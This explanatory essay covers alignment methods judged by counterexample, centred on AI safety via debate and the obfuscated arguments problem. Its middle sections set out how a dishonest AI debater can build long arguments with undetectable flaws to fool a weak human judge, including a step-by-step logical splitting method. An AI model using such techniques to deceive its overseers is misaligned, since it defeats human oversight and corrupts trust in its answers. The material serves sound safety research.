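# Alignment methods judged by counterexample rather than experiment

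## What it means to judge an alignment method by argument

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. An alignment method is a procedure for doing this, usually a way of training a model but sometimes a way of inspecting one. Researchers mostly judge these methods by trying them out, but they have judged a few influential proposals by counterexample. Someone described a situation in which the method would fail, often one that no existing system could get into, and other researchers changed course in response. This practice is closer to cryptography than to ordinary machine learning, and how much it can establish is an open question.

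### Supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor

Most AI training relies on human supervision. On the easiest tasks, such as labelling a picture or picking up a block, a person can show the system what to do. On harder tasks, a person can't demonstrate the work but can still judge the result. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a robot doing a backflip, where hardly anyone could control the joints but anyone can see whether the robot flipped. On still harder tasks, a person can neither do the work nor judge it, because the answer is too complicated or its flaw too subtle.

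Contracts are a good example of that last kind. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, so a language model that drafts contracts has to get every passage right. Paying experts to read a whole contract closely for each training example isn't feasible. A more basic problem is that the model learns from the supervisor's verdicts, so if the supervisor approves bad answers that look good, training rewards answers for how good they look.

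Scalable oversight is the search for ways a weaker supervisor can judge the work of a more capable AI system. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI lab using a scalable oversight protocol in production. Many proposals use other AI systems as overseers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists as a core gap that nobody has verified the alignment of those overseers either.

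An alignment method comes with a claim that a system trained with it will behave well even in cases that nobody will check, where its supervisor could not tell good behavior from bad. There is usually a second claim, that the method does not need vastly more computing power than an unsafe one, because few people would use it if it did. Some of the best-known counterexamples challenge only the second claim.

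### Four verdicts that sound alike

"This method is broken" can mean several things. Tests for prime numbers show the differences with less fog than any AI system does.

If n is an odd prime, dividing 2^(n − 1) by n always leaves a remainder of 1. The number 341 refutes the converse claim, that an odd number n is prime whenever this remainder is 1. Anyone can check this by hand. 2^10 is 1,024, which is 3 × 341 + 1, so it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 341. 2^340 is 2^10 raised to the power 34, so it also leaves 1. But 341 is 11 × 31, so it is not prime. This one counterexample makes the claim false, however many other numbers it holds for.

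The test rarely fails in practice. Of the 11,408,012,595 odd composite (non-prime) numbers below 25 billion, it wrongly identifies only 21,853 as prime, about one in 522,000. Neither 341 nor a list of a thousand such exceptions would refute the weaker claim that the test errs on fewer than 1% of these composites.

The test's low error rate can be relied on only if nobody chooses the numbers to fool it. An attacker who wants it to accept a composite number will submit one of the 21,853 every time, and the error rate will then be 100%. How often a method fails in practice depends on which cases come up, and a system that has learned to win approval may produce the cases where the method fails.

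A guarantee can also be unproved, which reflects a gap in people's knowledge rather than a flaw in the method. The Baillie–PSW test combines a relative of the test above with one of a different design, and each half has its own list of exceptions. Nobody has found a number on both lists or proved that none exists, so the test may be perfect.

Finally, a method may work only under a named assumption. Gary Miller's primality test of 1976 never errs if the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture with deep consequences for the primes, is true. For fifty years that "if" stood. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, proved the hypothesis for what mathematicians call Dirichlet L-functions, as the International Business Times reported in *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). That is the form Miller's test needs. The guarantee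 became unconditional without anyone touching the test. (Users won't notice, because they had always preferred faster tests.)

These verdicts are easily confused in arguments about AI safety. For example, a critic may describe one possible failure that disproves a guarantee, and readers conclude that the method is useless. Or people may treat a method as a solution because a theorem supports it, even though nobody has checked the theorem's assumption in real models.

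### Counterexample, theorem and experiment

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets fairly definite rules for an informal counterexample. The critic describes a situation in enough detail to show the method leading to the outcome it should prevent. The situation must be consistent with itself and with the laws of physics, but it need not be likely, because the method should work however the world could turn out. The critic may leave details vague, as in a proof sketch, provided that someone could fill them in on demand.

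A counterexample can turn out to be impossible once its details are filled in. Paul Christiano, who helped develop several of these proposals, gives an example in *My research methodology*. To test a scheme for finding models of the world that people can understand, he imagined an AI that predicts its video feed by simulating every atom, without ever working out how atoms relate to anything a person would recognise. This was impossible because the computer running the simulation is part of the world, so it would have to simulate itself in full detail. Christiano dropped that story, but found that a less extreme one, in which the AI's concepts are merely alien to humans, raised the same problem, so his objection to the scheme still held.

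An impossibility theorem proves that every method of some kind fails wherever certain premises hold, so adjusting such a method can't fix it. Critics have to argue instead that real models violate the premises or that the definitions miss what people wanted. Proofs about alignment can also contain mistakes, including proofs that a method works. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) disclose in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that an earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which came from how they had defined a key condition. Three of the six authors found and fixed it.

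Experiments measure how often a method errs on particular models and tasks. They suit claims such as "errs less than 1% of the time". If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of 299 error-free trials would be just under 5%, so 299 error-free trials are decent evidence that the rate is lower. No number of trials can show that a method never errs. Even the 1% claim depends on later cases resembling the trials and on the experimenter being able to recognise an error. The second condition is hard to meet in scalable oversight, which concerns tasks for which nobody has an answer key. Experimenters get around this by choosing questions they can answer and hiding the answers from the judge. This tests a judge who lacks information, and the results may or may not carry over to a judge who lacks ability.

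The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* is most optimistic about automating work that people can evaluate through experimental feedback or formal methods, and calls the rest "conceptual alignment research". Informal counterexamples mostly fall under conceptual research.

Researchers who judge methods by argument must also choose how strict to be. Under a worst-case standard, a method must work in every situation that nobody can rule out, however unlikely. Christiano uses this standard and wants an algorithm for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends with an AI strategically deceiving people and resisting correction. A commenter on *My research methodology* contrasted this with a typical-case standard, under which researchers also search hard for failures but stop once failure no longer looks like the most likely outcome. The same counterexample can therefore rule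 out a method under the worst-case standard but not under the typical-case one. Passing is provisional under either standard. Christiano doesn't expect a proof of safety even for a method that passes, only convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to break it.

### What a weak judge can settle with help

In 1985, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a weak judge checks the claims of a powerful, untrustworthy prover. Two terms from that field recur throughout the alignment literature. Completeness means that the judge accepts a correct claim when someone defends it honestly. Soundness means that the judge rejects a false claim however cleverly someone defends it. Either property is trivial to achieve alone. For example, a judge who rejects every claim is sound, but is useless because they never accept a correct one.

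Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the pair exactly for debates between two AI systems, using two probabilities, c above one half and s below it. If the claim is true, a debater who defends it honestly must win with probability at least c against every possible opponent, including those with unlimited computing power. If the claim is false, a debater who defends it may win with probability at most s, whatever strategy they use. The definition therefore covers the worst case rather than an average over opponents. Any fixed gap between c and s is enough, because repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens it.

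How much such a judge can settle depends on the help available. Complexity theory, which classifies questions by difficulty, limits the judge to polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For a question 100 symbols long, a procedure that takes the cube of the length needs a million steps, while one that doubles its work with every added symbol needs more than 10^30, too many to be practical. Each class below contains the questions that a polynomial-time judge can settle with a certain kind of help.

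| Class | Help the judge gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | None | Is this number prime? |
| NP | A written proof short enough to check in full | Does this number have a factor below a given bound? |
| MA | The same, but the judge may use chance and may err up to a third of the time | Will this plan work, given a long written case for it and human judgements that vary? |
| PSPACE | A long exchange with a powerful prover the judge does not trust, or a debate between two | Who wins this Go position, with a limit on turns? |
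| NEXP | A proof far too long to read, which the judge probes by questioning provers | Can three colours fill an astronomically large network, described by a short program, with no two neighbours alike? |

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that, with NP-style help, a weak judge can get a reliable answer from a far stronger prover. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, explains that the proof runs to about 17 million lines of code, more than any human could check, yet the small core program of the proof language Lean can check it step by step.

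Irving and colleagues matched these classes to ways of training AI. P corresponds to learning from human examples, and NP to learning from human approval. PSPACE corresponds to debate, which they illustrate by counting primes. Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice splits that half again, and so on until a single number remains, which the judge tests for primality. For a range of 2^100 numbers this takes about a hundred rounds. The judge only adds, subtracts and tests one number. Bob has the harder job, because he must always know which half is wrong, and the theorem assumes he has unlimited computing power to work it out. An added rule called cross-examination extends debate to NEXP.

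Irving and colleagues present the link between debate and complexity theory as an analogy and leave it to experiment whether debate works with people. There is also a technical reason for caution. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that exchanges with a single untrusted prover suffice to check the answer to any question in PSPACE, provided the question has an exact mathematical definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the theorem fails in the setting that matters for alignment, where the computation can consult a black box, such as a human opinion whose workings can't be inspected. They recover efficient checking by making two provers compete.

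### The question and the four methods

When, then, did argument alone tell researchers something reliable about a method? Four methods give material for an answer:

- Debate trains two AI systems to argue before a judge whose verdict sets their reward.
- Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, aims to train a model to report what it knows, including things its supervisors cannot see.
- Truth probes are small classifiers that try to read off a model's internal activity whether a statement is true.
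- Learning goals from behaviour means working out what a person wants from what the person does.

The label "by argument" only partly fits debate. Its best-known weakness is that a long argument for a false conclusion may have only a few flaws, which neither debater can locate. Theorists had foreseen this problem, but researchers were persuaded of it only after human players encountered it in actual debates.

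## The obfuscated arguments problem in AI debate

The theorem about debate assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Researchers hoped that real debaters' limited computing power would matter little, but Paul Christiano and OpenAI researcher Elizabeth Barnes gave up that hope after studying debates between people about physics puzzles.

### The rules of the game

Two AI debaters see the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and then a human judge reads the transcript and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum. Neither debater has to defend a false answer, since they choose their own answers and may choose the same one.

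Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. The debate skips most of what a guidebook would cover, because each reply attacks one weak point in the previous statement. If Alice changes her answer to Hawaii, she loses, because she has conceded that Bali is better than Alaska.

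All the possible statements and replies form a tree, and the right answer may depend on the whole tree, but the judge sees only one path through it. That path is good evidence only if both debaters played well, because then Bob would have attacked a worse flaw if there had been one. The main purpose of a transcript is therefore to supply a reward for training, not to convince anyone by itself. After enough training, the model should give honest answers from the start, because dishonest ones lose. A user of the finished system then needs only the opening answer.

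This depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Language models were too weak to test it in 2018, so Irving and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits. A judge program that saw six random pixels named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the six pixels, and the dishonest one had to commit to a false digit in advance, the judge was right 88.9% of the time. This was encouraging, but the game was small enough for a search program to find strong moves, so the result isn't evidence about debates where the best move is too hard to find.

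### A theorem about perfect players

For their theorem, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time procedure H. It takes the question q and the debaters' statements x0, x1, x2 and so on, and either accepts or rejects. Alice wants it to accept and Bob wants it to reject. If both play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when:

*there is an x0 such that for every x1 there is an x2 such that … H(q, x0, x1, x2, …) accepts.*

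Alice makes the "there is" choices and Bob makes the "for every" choices. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the question's length, then by a textbook result the questions that fit this pattern are exactly those in PSPACE. So for any question in PSPACE, some judge of this limited kind will get the right answer by watching perfect players.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the judge can skip most of the transcript, since the number of queries needed grows only logarithmically with the problem's size. Perfect play is the hard part. With 100 yes-or-no statements, there are more than 10^30 possible debates, and a perfect player must choose every statement as though it knew how all those debates would end.

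Nobody expected real models to do this. Barnes and Christiano later described the hope that a trained model would have found clever ways to represent problems that are hopelessly large in human terms. Debaters could then explain to the judge only the small part of the representation they disagreed about.

### Debates between people

In the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano, Irving and Long Ouyang tested debate at OpenAI with human players. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the work in *Writeup*. People who understood physics well played the AI systems, and people who didn't were the judges. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but mislead most people. For example, when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise? (It stays the same.) One player argued honestly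 for the right answer and the other argued for a wrong one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

Free-form debates didn't work, even with clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest player would steer the conversation away from the weak point by pretending to misunderstand a question or answering it with another question. The team responded with stricter rules. Each player had to support an answer with a few short claims, the opponent objected to some of them, and the next round covered only one objection. Whoever won the last and narrowest round won the debate.

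Each new rule tended to create another loophole. If the dishonest player sometimes got to choose the next topic, they could return to the same question forever, so the team deducted a small part of a player's score each time they chose. An honest player regains these points on reaching the flaw in an argument, but a dishonest player attacking a sound argument never does.

Probabilities caused a subtler problem. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a player who says 99.99% will look better than one who says 98% in 98 cases out of 100. The team therefore stopped counting wins and scored the players by how much evidence each outcome gave for one player's probability over the other's. The player who exaggerates still gains a little in those 98 cases, but loses more than 260 times as much in each of the other two, and so scores worse overall.

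Many of the paid online workers who judged the debates were inattentive. By the end of 2020, the team accepted only people who answered five out of five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. This selected for careful readers who knew little physics, and who were therefore in roughly the same position as a human supervising a more capable AI.

Ambiguity was the hardest problem the team believed it had fixed. In one debate, the dishonest player argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If the opponent challenged the displacement claim, the dishonest player could say "the iceberg" meant the ice alone, which does displace more. If the opponent challenged the step from there to the overflow, the dishonest player could say it meant the ice and the air bubble together.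 The honest player had 250 characters to explain this trick to a judge who found the whole subject confusing.

The team's answer was cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, a copy of that debater is saved, and the opponent can question the copy later. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't pick the convenient meaning. If it answers consistently, the honest debater attacks whichever part of the argument that answer makes false. If it contradicts itself, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. AI models are easy to copy, but the human players had to approximate copying, for instance by replaying the debate from an earlier round.

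Cross-examination extends debate to NEXP by countering a similar trick. A dishonest debater may rely on something too long to write down in a debate, such as the full state of an enormous computation, and describe it too vaguely to be refuted. The honest debater can ask copies of the opponent for single bits of it, forcing the opponent to commit to one version, and then locate the faulty step. But this proof also needs debaters who can work with exponentially large objects.

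### Arguments that neither side can check

The human players couldn't do that. Barnes, for example, once played both sides of a question about which of two pipes would squirt water further. She was confident that without friction they would squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the other side, she used Bernoulli's principle, that the pressure in a fluid is lower where it flows faster, which seemed to imply that one jet would go further. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the error, even though neither debater could hide anything from the other.

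Barnes and colleagues called this the long computation problem. It also affects counting debates like the one about primes. Suppose Alice and Bob can count exactly only over short ranges and must estimate the rest. Alice overstates the total and spreads the excess evenly over both halves of the range. Neither half looks worse, so Bob has to guess which to challenge, and on average the half he picks contains half of the remaining error. If the estimates are good and the total is too high by 1,000, about one unit of error remains after ten guesses. After twenty, there is only about one chance in a thousand that any remains. By the time the range is short enough to count, Alice's figure for it is probably correct, so counting it does not expose her lie.

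In December 2020 Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, presented this as a general strategy, with its present name. An obfuscated argument meets these conditions:

- Both debaters know that its conclusion is false.
- A small number of flawed steps make it invalid.
- It is so long that checking steps at random would probably miss them all.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest one can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

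The strategy works because some honest arguments are also long and complicated, and a few errors would ruin them too. A dishonest debater can claim that such an argument contains a flaw that is too hard to find. The honest debater might answer that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. But this may be false, or the honest debater may be unable to show it to the judge.

In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who trusts it, and another who insists that it must be wrong somewhere. Any step the judge checks is always correct in the honest case and almost always correct in the dishonest one. If the judge accepts any argument that nobody can refute, false claims will be accepted and debate loses its soundness. Rejecting long arguments instead means rejecting true claims, so debate loses its completeness. Calling a draw doesn't help much. *An alignment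 safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes obfuscation as a way to force a draw, and debate is useless for hard questions if most of them end that way.

### One false claim in a million

Barnes and Christiano also state the strategy precisely with an example from formal logic. In logic, "A implies F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Suppose that F is false and Alice wants to prove it anyway. She picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true and that neither debater can settle. Then she claims both A and "A implies F", which together prove F. Exactly one of her claims is false, either "A implies F" if A is true or A itself if it is not. Bob knows that one of them is false but can't tell which.

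When Bob challenges either claim, Alice does the same again. To defend A, she picks another unsettled statement B and claims "B implies A" and "(B implies A) implies A". To defend "A implies F", she uses an unsettled statement C. Her case for F now rests on four claims:

| Alice's claim | It is false only if |
|---|---|
| B implies A | A is false and B is true |
| (B implies A) implies A | A is false and B is false |
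| C implies (A implies F) | A is true and C is true |
| (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F) | A is true and C is false |

Exactly one condition in the right-hand column holds, whatever the truth about A, B and C. So exactly one of the four claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

Every further round of splitting doubles the number of claims and still leaves one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and a random check has just under a 0.1% chance of finding the false one. After twenty rounds there are 1,048,576, and the chance is about one in a million. The judge would have to check more than half a million claims for an even chance of finding it. Finding a single claim true is almost no evidence that the argument is honest, since an honest argument always passes that test and this one passes it 99.9999% of the time. Alice doesn't have to do much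 work either, because a debate follows only one path and she needs just twenty unsettled statements to get to the bottom.

The same method works in ordinary language, although claims like those in the table would not impress a judge. The dishonest debater picks a relevant sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong. The sub-claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge accepts it. The debater argues for it, then repeats the process on whatever the opponent challenges. Eventually, they either end up defending something true or have collected enough false premises to prove nearly anything.

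### A number that nobody can factor

Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is the 617-digit product of two large primes that nobody has made public. Suppose the question is whether it has any prime factors besides itself. Bob runs a test that shows the number isn't prime but doesn't find its factors, and he adds a proof that the test is reliable. Alice chooses a number X so that a factor seems equally likely on either side, then claims there is no factor below X and none above it. Bob knows she must be wrong about at least one side, but if he could reliably tell which, he could factor RSA-2048. Alice also says Bob's proof contains an error that she can't locate.

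As of December 2026, nobody is publicly known to be able to factor RSA-2048. Stephen Weis's *RSA-896* (2026) reports factoring a much smaller, 896-bit number with Claude's help. The factoring took about ten days and thousands of chips, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) have since disclosed weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they named no algorithm.

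Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the two arguments look too different. Bob could explain to the judge that finding an error in a fairly short proof is much easier than factoring a huge number. If Alice can't find an error in the proof, there probably isn't one, whereas Bob's failure to find a factor means very little. On most questions, an honest debater can't point to such a contrast. Even in mathematics, people have believed incorrect proofs for years.

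### The physics trees

The more worrying examples were the dishonest argument trees that Barnes and Christiano published for three of the physics puzzles, about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. In each tree, the early branches don't indicate which half contains the mistake, and the only apparent way to find it is to inspect every node. As far as they could tell, they could build such a tree for every physics question they had been studying.

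Researchers looked for a way to distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones. One candidate sign was that an obfuscated argument doesn't reflect how its author came to believe the conclusion, but this is often true of honest arguments too. An expert who solves a problem using shortcuts and intuition must then build a different argument for a judge who has neither.

Barnes and Christiano also considered length, so they wrote out some honest arguments for comparison. These already had around 30 nodes each with less than half of the tree expanded. The debaters hardly disagreed at the ends of the branches, where the judge has to decide. Their widest disagreement was over a claim that one considered about 100% likely and the other 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.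 Small doubts matter because they compound over many steps. If an argument needs 30 independent steps to be right, its conclusion has a 74% chance of being right when the judge is 99% sure of each step, but a 29% chance when the judge is 96% sure.

One reader of the post suggested holding a separate debate about whether an argument is suspicious. The reply was that this was the obvious next step, but that the grounds for suspicion may be impossible to defend in a debate. For example, a physicist who has solved many similar problems may sense that an approach will get messy but be unable to say more. Another reader proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments at the start, so that each could search the other's for unsupported statements. This works only for arguments short enough to write out.

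### What the judge can still trust

That restriction applies generally. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have limited computing power, the judge can trust essentially only what the debaters could have verified in full. The complexity class of debate between polynomial-time debaters falls from PSPACE or NEXP to MA, where the judge needs a complete written proof. There is then little need for a debate, because both sides could write out their proofs and a model trained to imitate a human checker could go through them line by line.

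Debate would still help with arguments too long for an unaided person, provided they were short compared with the computation used in training. It would also help with robust arguments, which stay correct unless many steps are wrong. If an argument fails only when at least a tenth of its steps are flawed, 29 random checks will find a flaw with a probability of 95%, whether it has a thousand steps or a billion. Random checks give no such assurance for an argument that a single bad step can ruin. Later protocols rely on a version of this distinction.

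Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no justification that is short or robust enough. An expert can be justifiably 90% confident in an answer but unable to lay out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check at every step. The expert's reasoning is compact because it uses concepts that the expert trusts from past success. The answers of an AI system that has learned from a vast amount of data are likely to be even harder to justify step by step. Barnes and Christiano therefore thought supervisors would need another way to decide when to trust what a model has learned from its data.

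This undermines the hope that real debaters would come close enough to perfect ones for the theorem to be a useful guide, but it doesn't refute the theorem.

### What the human debates added

Most of the problem was known beforehand, and Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that Irving and others had raised it in general form years earlier. In 2018 Irving and colleagues listed the debaters' unlimited computing power among the assumptions that better theoretical models should change. They also asked whether a debater could make a logical-looking statement with a hidden flaw that the other debater would fail to point out. A theorist could have written the RSA example without observing any debates.

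Barnes and Christiano claim as new only the observation that a dishonest player in a natural-language debate can often create such a situation, and that it is hard to tell from honest play. Without this observation, people could have treated the RSA example as an oddity and banned arguments of that type. But if the strategy also works on puzzles about icebergs, there may be no particular type of argument that people could ban to prevent it.

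The evidence for this is thin, though. When a reader asked whether the team had shown the transcripts to other experts to see if they could find the flaws, the answer was "Not systematically". In April 2021 Barnes told Daniel Filan on his podcast that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that the strategy works. They had constructed a number of these arguments, looked them over and found them convincing, but she didn't think this should necessarily convince other people. She suspected she might notice something odd about an obfuscated argument in mechanics, where arguments from energy tend to be simpler, but said she would have no such instinct in quantum physics.

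So the trees show that skilled people can write arguments that they themselves find hard to fault. They don't give a success rate or measure how often an independent physicist would spot the flaw. They could also understate the problem. People may not be naturally good at this strategy, as the same reply to the reader noted, and AI systems trained to win debates might be much better at it.

Researchers still accepted the problem. Barnes told Filan that it made debate much less powerful than she had hoped, and she was no longer working on debate by then. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite the human debates as evidence that obfuscation arises naturally and that training may tend towards it, a stronger reading than Barnes gave. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats the problem as open and states that a debater facing an obfuscated argument can do no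 better than guess at random.

### The same problem without an opponent

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand Christiano's earlier proposal, iterated amplification. In amplification, a person breaks a question too hard to answer directly into sub-questions, an AI model answers these, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer directly, which makes it a better helper for the next, harder question. After many repetitions, the model should be able to do what an enormous tree of cooperating people could do. Debate corresponds to the standard definition of PSPACE by games with polynomially many moves, and amplification to the standard definition by recursion to polynomial depth, so Irving and colleagues expected the two methods to have similar strengths.

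Amplification shares this weakness with debate. It has no dishonest debater, but a person can accidentally break a question into sub-questions that the model can't answer. Suppose someone tests whether RSA-2048 is prime by dividing the range in which its smaller factor could lie into a million intervals and asking whether each contains the factor. A model that can't factor the number will do best to answer "no" every time. It will be right about 999,999 intervals and wrong about one, and the combined answer will be that RSA-2048 is prime.

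A good breakdown that leads to a right answer can look just like a bad one that leads to a wrong answer unless someone expands the whole tree, which amplification was meant to make unnecessary. This argument about amplification has had much less scrutiny than the one about debate. It takes up only a few lines in the comments under Barnes and Christiano's post, with a promise of a fuller version that a later reader looked for and couldn't find.

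## Attempts to repair debate by proof

Barnes and Christiano left theorists with the well-defined task of finding rules under which an honest debater with ordinary computing power beats a dishonest one. Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind has worked on it with Irving and others, and three sets of rules appeared between 2023 and 2026. Each comes with a theorem that covers only some questions. The latest also has a proof that, under certain assumptions, no other rules could do much better.

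### Writing out every step

A debater can obfuscate only by making claims without spelling out everything that supports them, so the 2023 rules require Alice to write out her whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. Bob then points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge checks only that step, asking a human at most one question, and Alice wins if the step is right.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this doubly-efficient debate, because both the debaters and the judge can work with limited resources. If the argument has T steps, an honest debater needs computing time of order T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays fixed however large T is. Bob can find a false step without special insight by going through the argument from the start and predicting what a person would say about each step, which language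 models learn to do from their training data. The trick with RSA-2048 fails here because Alice would have to write out a check of every possible factor, and there are far too many.

*Debate is efficient with your time* calculates how much the judge must read in a similar scheme, where Alice writes down the value of every logic gate in a computation. With about a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits. Twenty identify the gate that Bob disputes, and the other three are that gate's output and two inputs. But this result assumes all-powerful debaters, so it has no bearing on obfuscation.

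Human judgements vary, which complicates the 2023 rules. Suppose an AI reviews the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn, with instructions to leave out any study that has a clear methodological flaw. People will disagree about which flaws are clear, so Alice states the probability that a person would see one in a given study, say 3/4. The debaters then make a random draw that has a 3/4 chance of counting the study as flawed. Each supplies a random number and they use the sum, which neither can bias alone. Bob may stop the debate at any point by disputing a probability, and the judge then puts that one question to many people. If the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4, Alice wins.

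This version needs an extra assumption, that small errors in the probabilities can't add up to a large error in the answer. Suppose a plan goes ahead only if 1,000 judgements all come out as "yes". If the chance of each "yes" is 99.9% rather than 100%, the plan's chance of going ahead drops from 100% to 37%, so an error of 0.1 percentage points in each judgement becomes an error of 63 points in the answer. The theorem requires a limit K on this amplification, and the number of human judgements grows with the square of K. The honest debater then wins at least three times in five, and repeating the debate improves the odds.

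The "fixed number" of judgements can be very large. With the constants in the published rules and K equal to 1, the judge needs about 20 million human answers to the disputed question to measure a proportion to within a sixth of a percentage point. Proofs of this kind rarely aim for good constants, and the version the team checked in Lean uses different ones, but the theorem still can't be used to estimate how many people a real debate would need.

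The theorem covers any question whose answer a person could verify by reading a complete argument of feasible length. This includes plans that an AI proposes and then justifies step by step, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider arguably the most important case for safety. But these questions form the class MA, and Barnes and Christiano had already said that debate can settle only this class when the debaters have limited computing power. The 2023 rules greatly reduce how much the judge has to read, but they don't let debate settle any of the questions that this limit had ruled out.

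### When the full argument is too long

A model may use shortcuts it learned in training to answer a question in a few steps, even when the reasoning a person could check is as long as the training data. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post by the team that wrote the 2023 rules, looks for a way to handle such cases.

The post describes the situation with two black boxes, one supplying human judgements and the other supplying the model's own shortcuts. The second box answers more questions but still returns "I don't know" for some. Anyone can expand an answer from it into a longer argument that uses only the first box. This suggests expanding only the disputed part. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and each would take 1,000 human-sized steps to justify. Alice writes the short version, Bob picks a step, Alice expands it, and Bob picks again. They need 2,000 steps instead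 of a million.

This fails because Alice can answer "yes" or "no" where the second box returns "I don't know", and get exactly one of those answers wrong. Bob can't tell which, so he has to check them all. This is the same obfuscation problem, stated precisely enough to test repairs against.

The post suggests a repair in which Bob tests a fresh copy of Alice, which hasn't seen the debate, on a problem he already knows the answer to. In the factoring example, he can multiply two primes of his own and ask the copy whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If the copy bluffs, he can catch it. But the post also gives a counterexample. Solving some puzzles, like those that cryptocurrencies use as proof of work, means finding an input that makes a scrambling function produce a prescribed output. Bob can't make up such a puzzle along with its solution, because finding even one solution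 is too hard.

Another difficulty, which a reader pointed out, is that the copy could simply say "I don't know". The team replied that this would count against Alice only if Bob's puzzle was about as hard as the original problem, and that they didn't know how to make that condition precise in a useful way. They were preparing a different protocol.

### Letting the honest debater be unsure

Under the earlier rules, Bob had to pick one claim and attack it, even when he knew only that some claim was false. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, presented rules that let him state probabilities instead. Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator. In the corrected version of July 2026, a debate goes like this:

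1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is "yes".
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on each other. For example, he can say that exactly one of ten is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one.
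4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities settles which sub-claims count as true for this round, and therefore whether the main claim does. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and they continue with that one. In the last round a human judgement replaces the random draw.

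Alice gains whatever Bob loses. Suppose she makes a false claim and hides the flaw in one of ten sub-claims, without knowing which one. Bob gives each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true. The sub-claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw the same way one level down, he is off by about one point. She can't find a probability of his that is badly wrong, so she earns almost nothing.

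Suppose Alice is honest and Bob lies. At some point true probabilities must replace his false ones, at the latest when a human judges the final claim, and Alice then collects a reward. The possible rewards grow each round, so this one outweighs everything she lost earlier.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can guarantee herself an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate and ρ measures how fragile her argument is. If she answers only 90% of questions correctly, Bob can hold her average to about 90% of that amount, so she never gains by lying. Bob needs more computing power than Alice to do this, but the extra amount does not grow exponentially with the length of the argument.

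The computation required grows by a factor of about eight for each sub-claim in a round. Ten sub-claims multiply it by about a billion, so the theorem is useful only when Alice divides claims into a few parts. The proof also shows only that a good Bob exists, not how to build him. It constructs his probabilities with a training procedure that nobody could run, because every step requires the correct answers. Ordinary training would still have to find him.

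The guarantee holds only on average over a set of questions, so Bob may still lose to a false argument on a particular one. Bob's winning strategy also depends on Alice's. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds, so developers would have to update Bob several times for every update to Alice during training.

### Arguments that survive small errors

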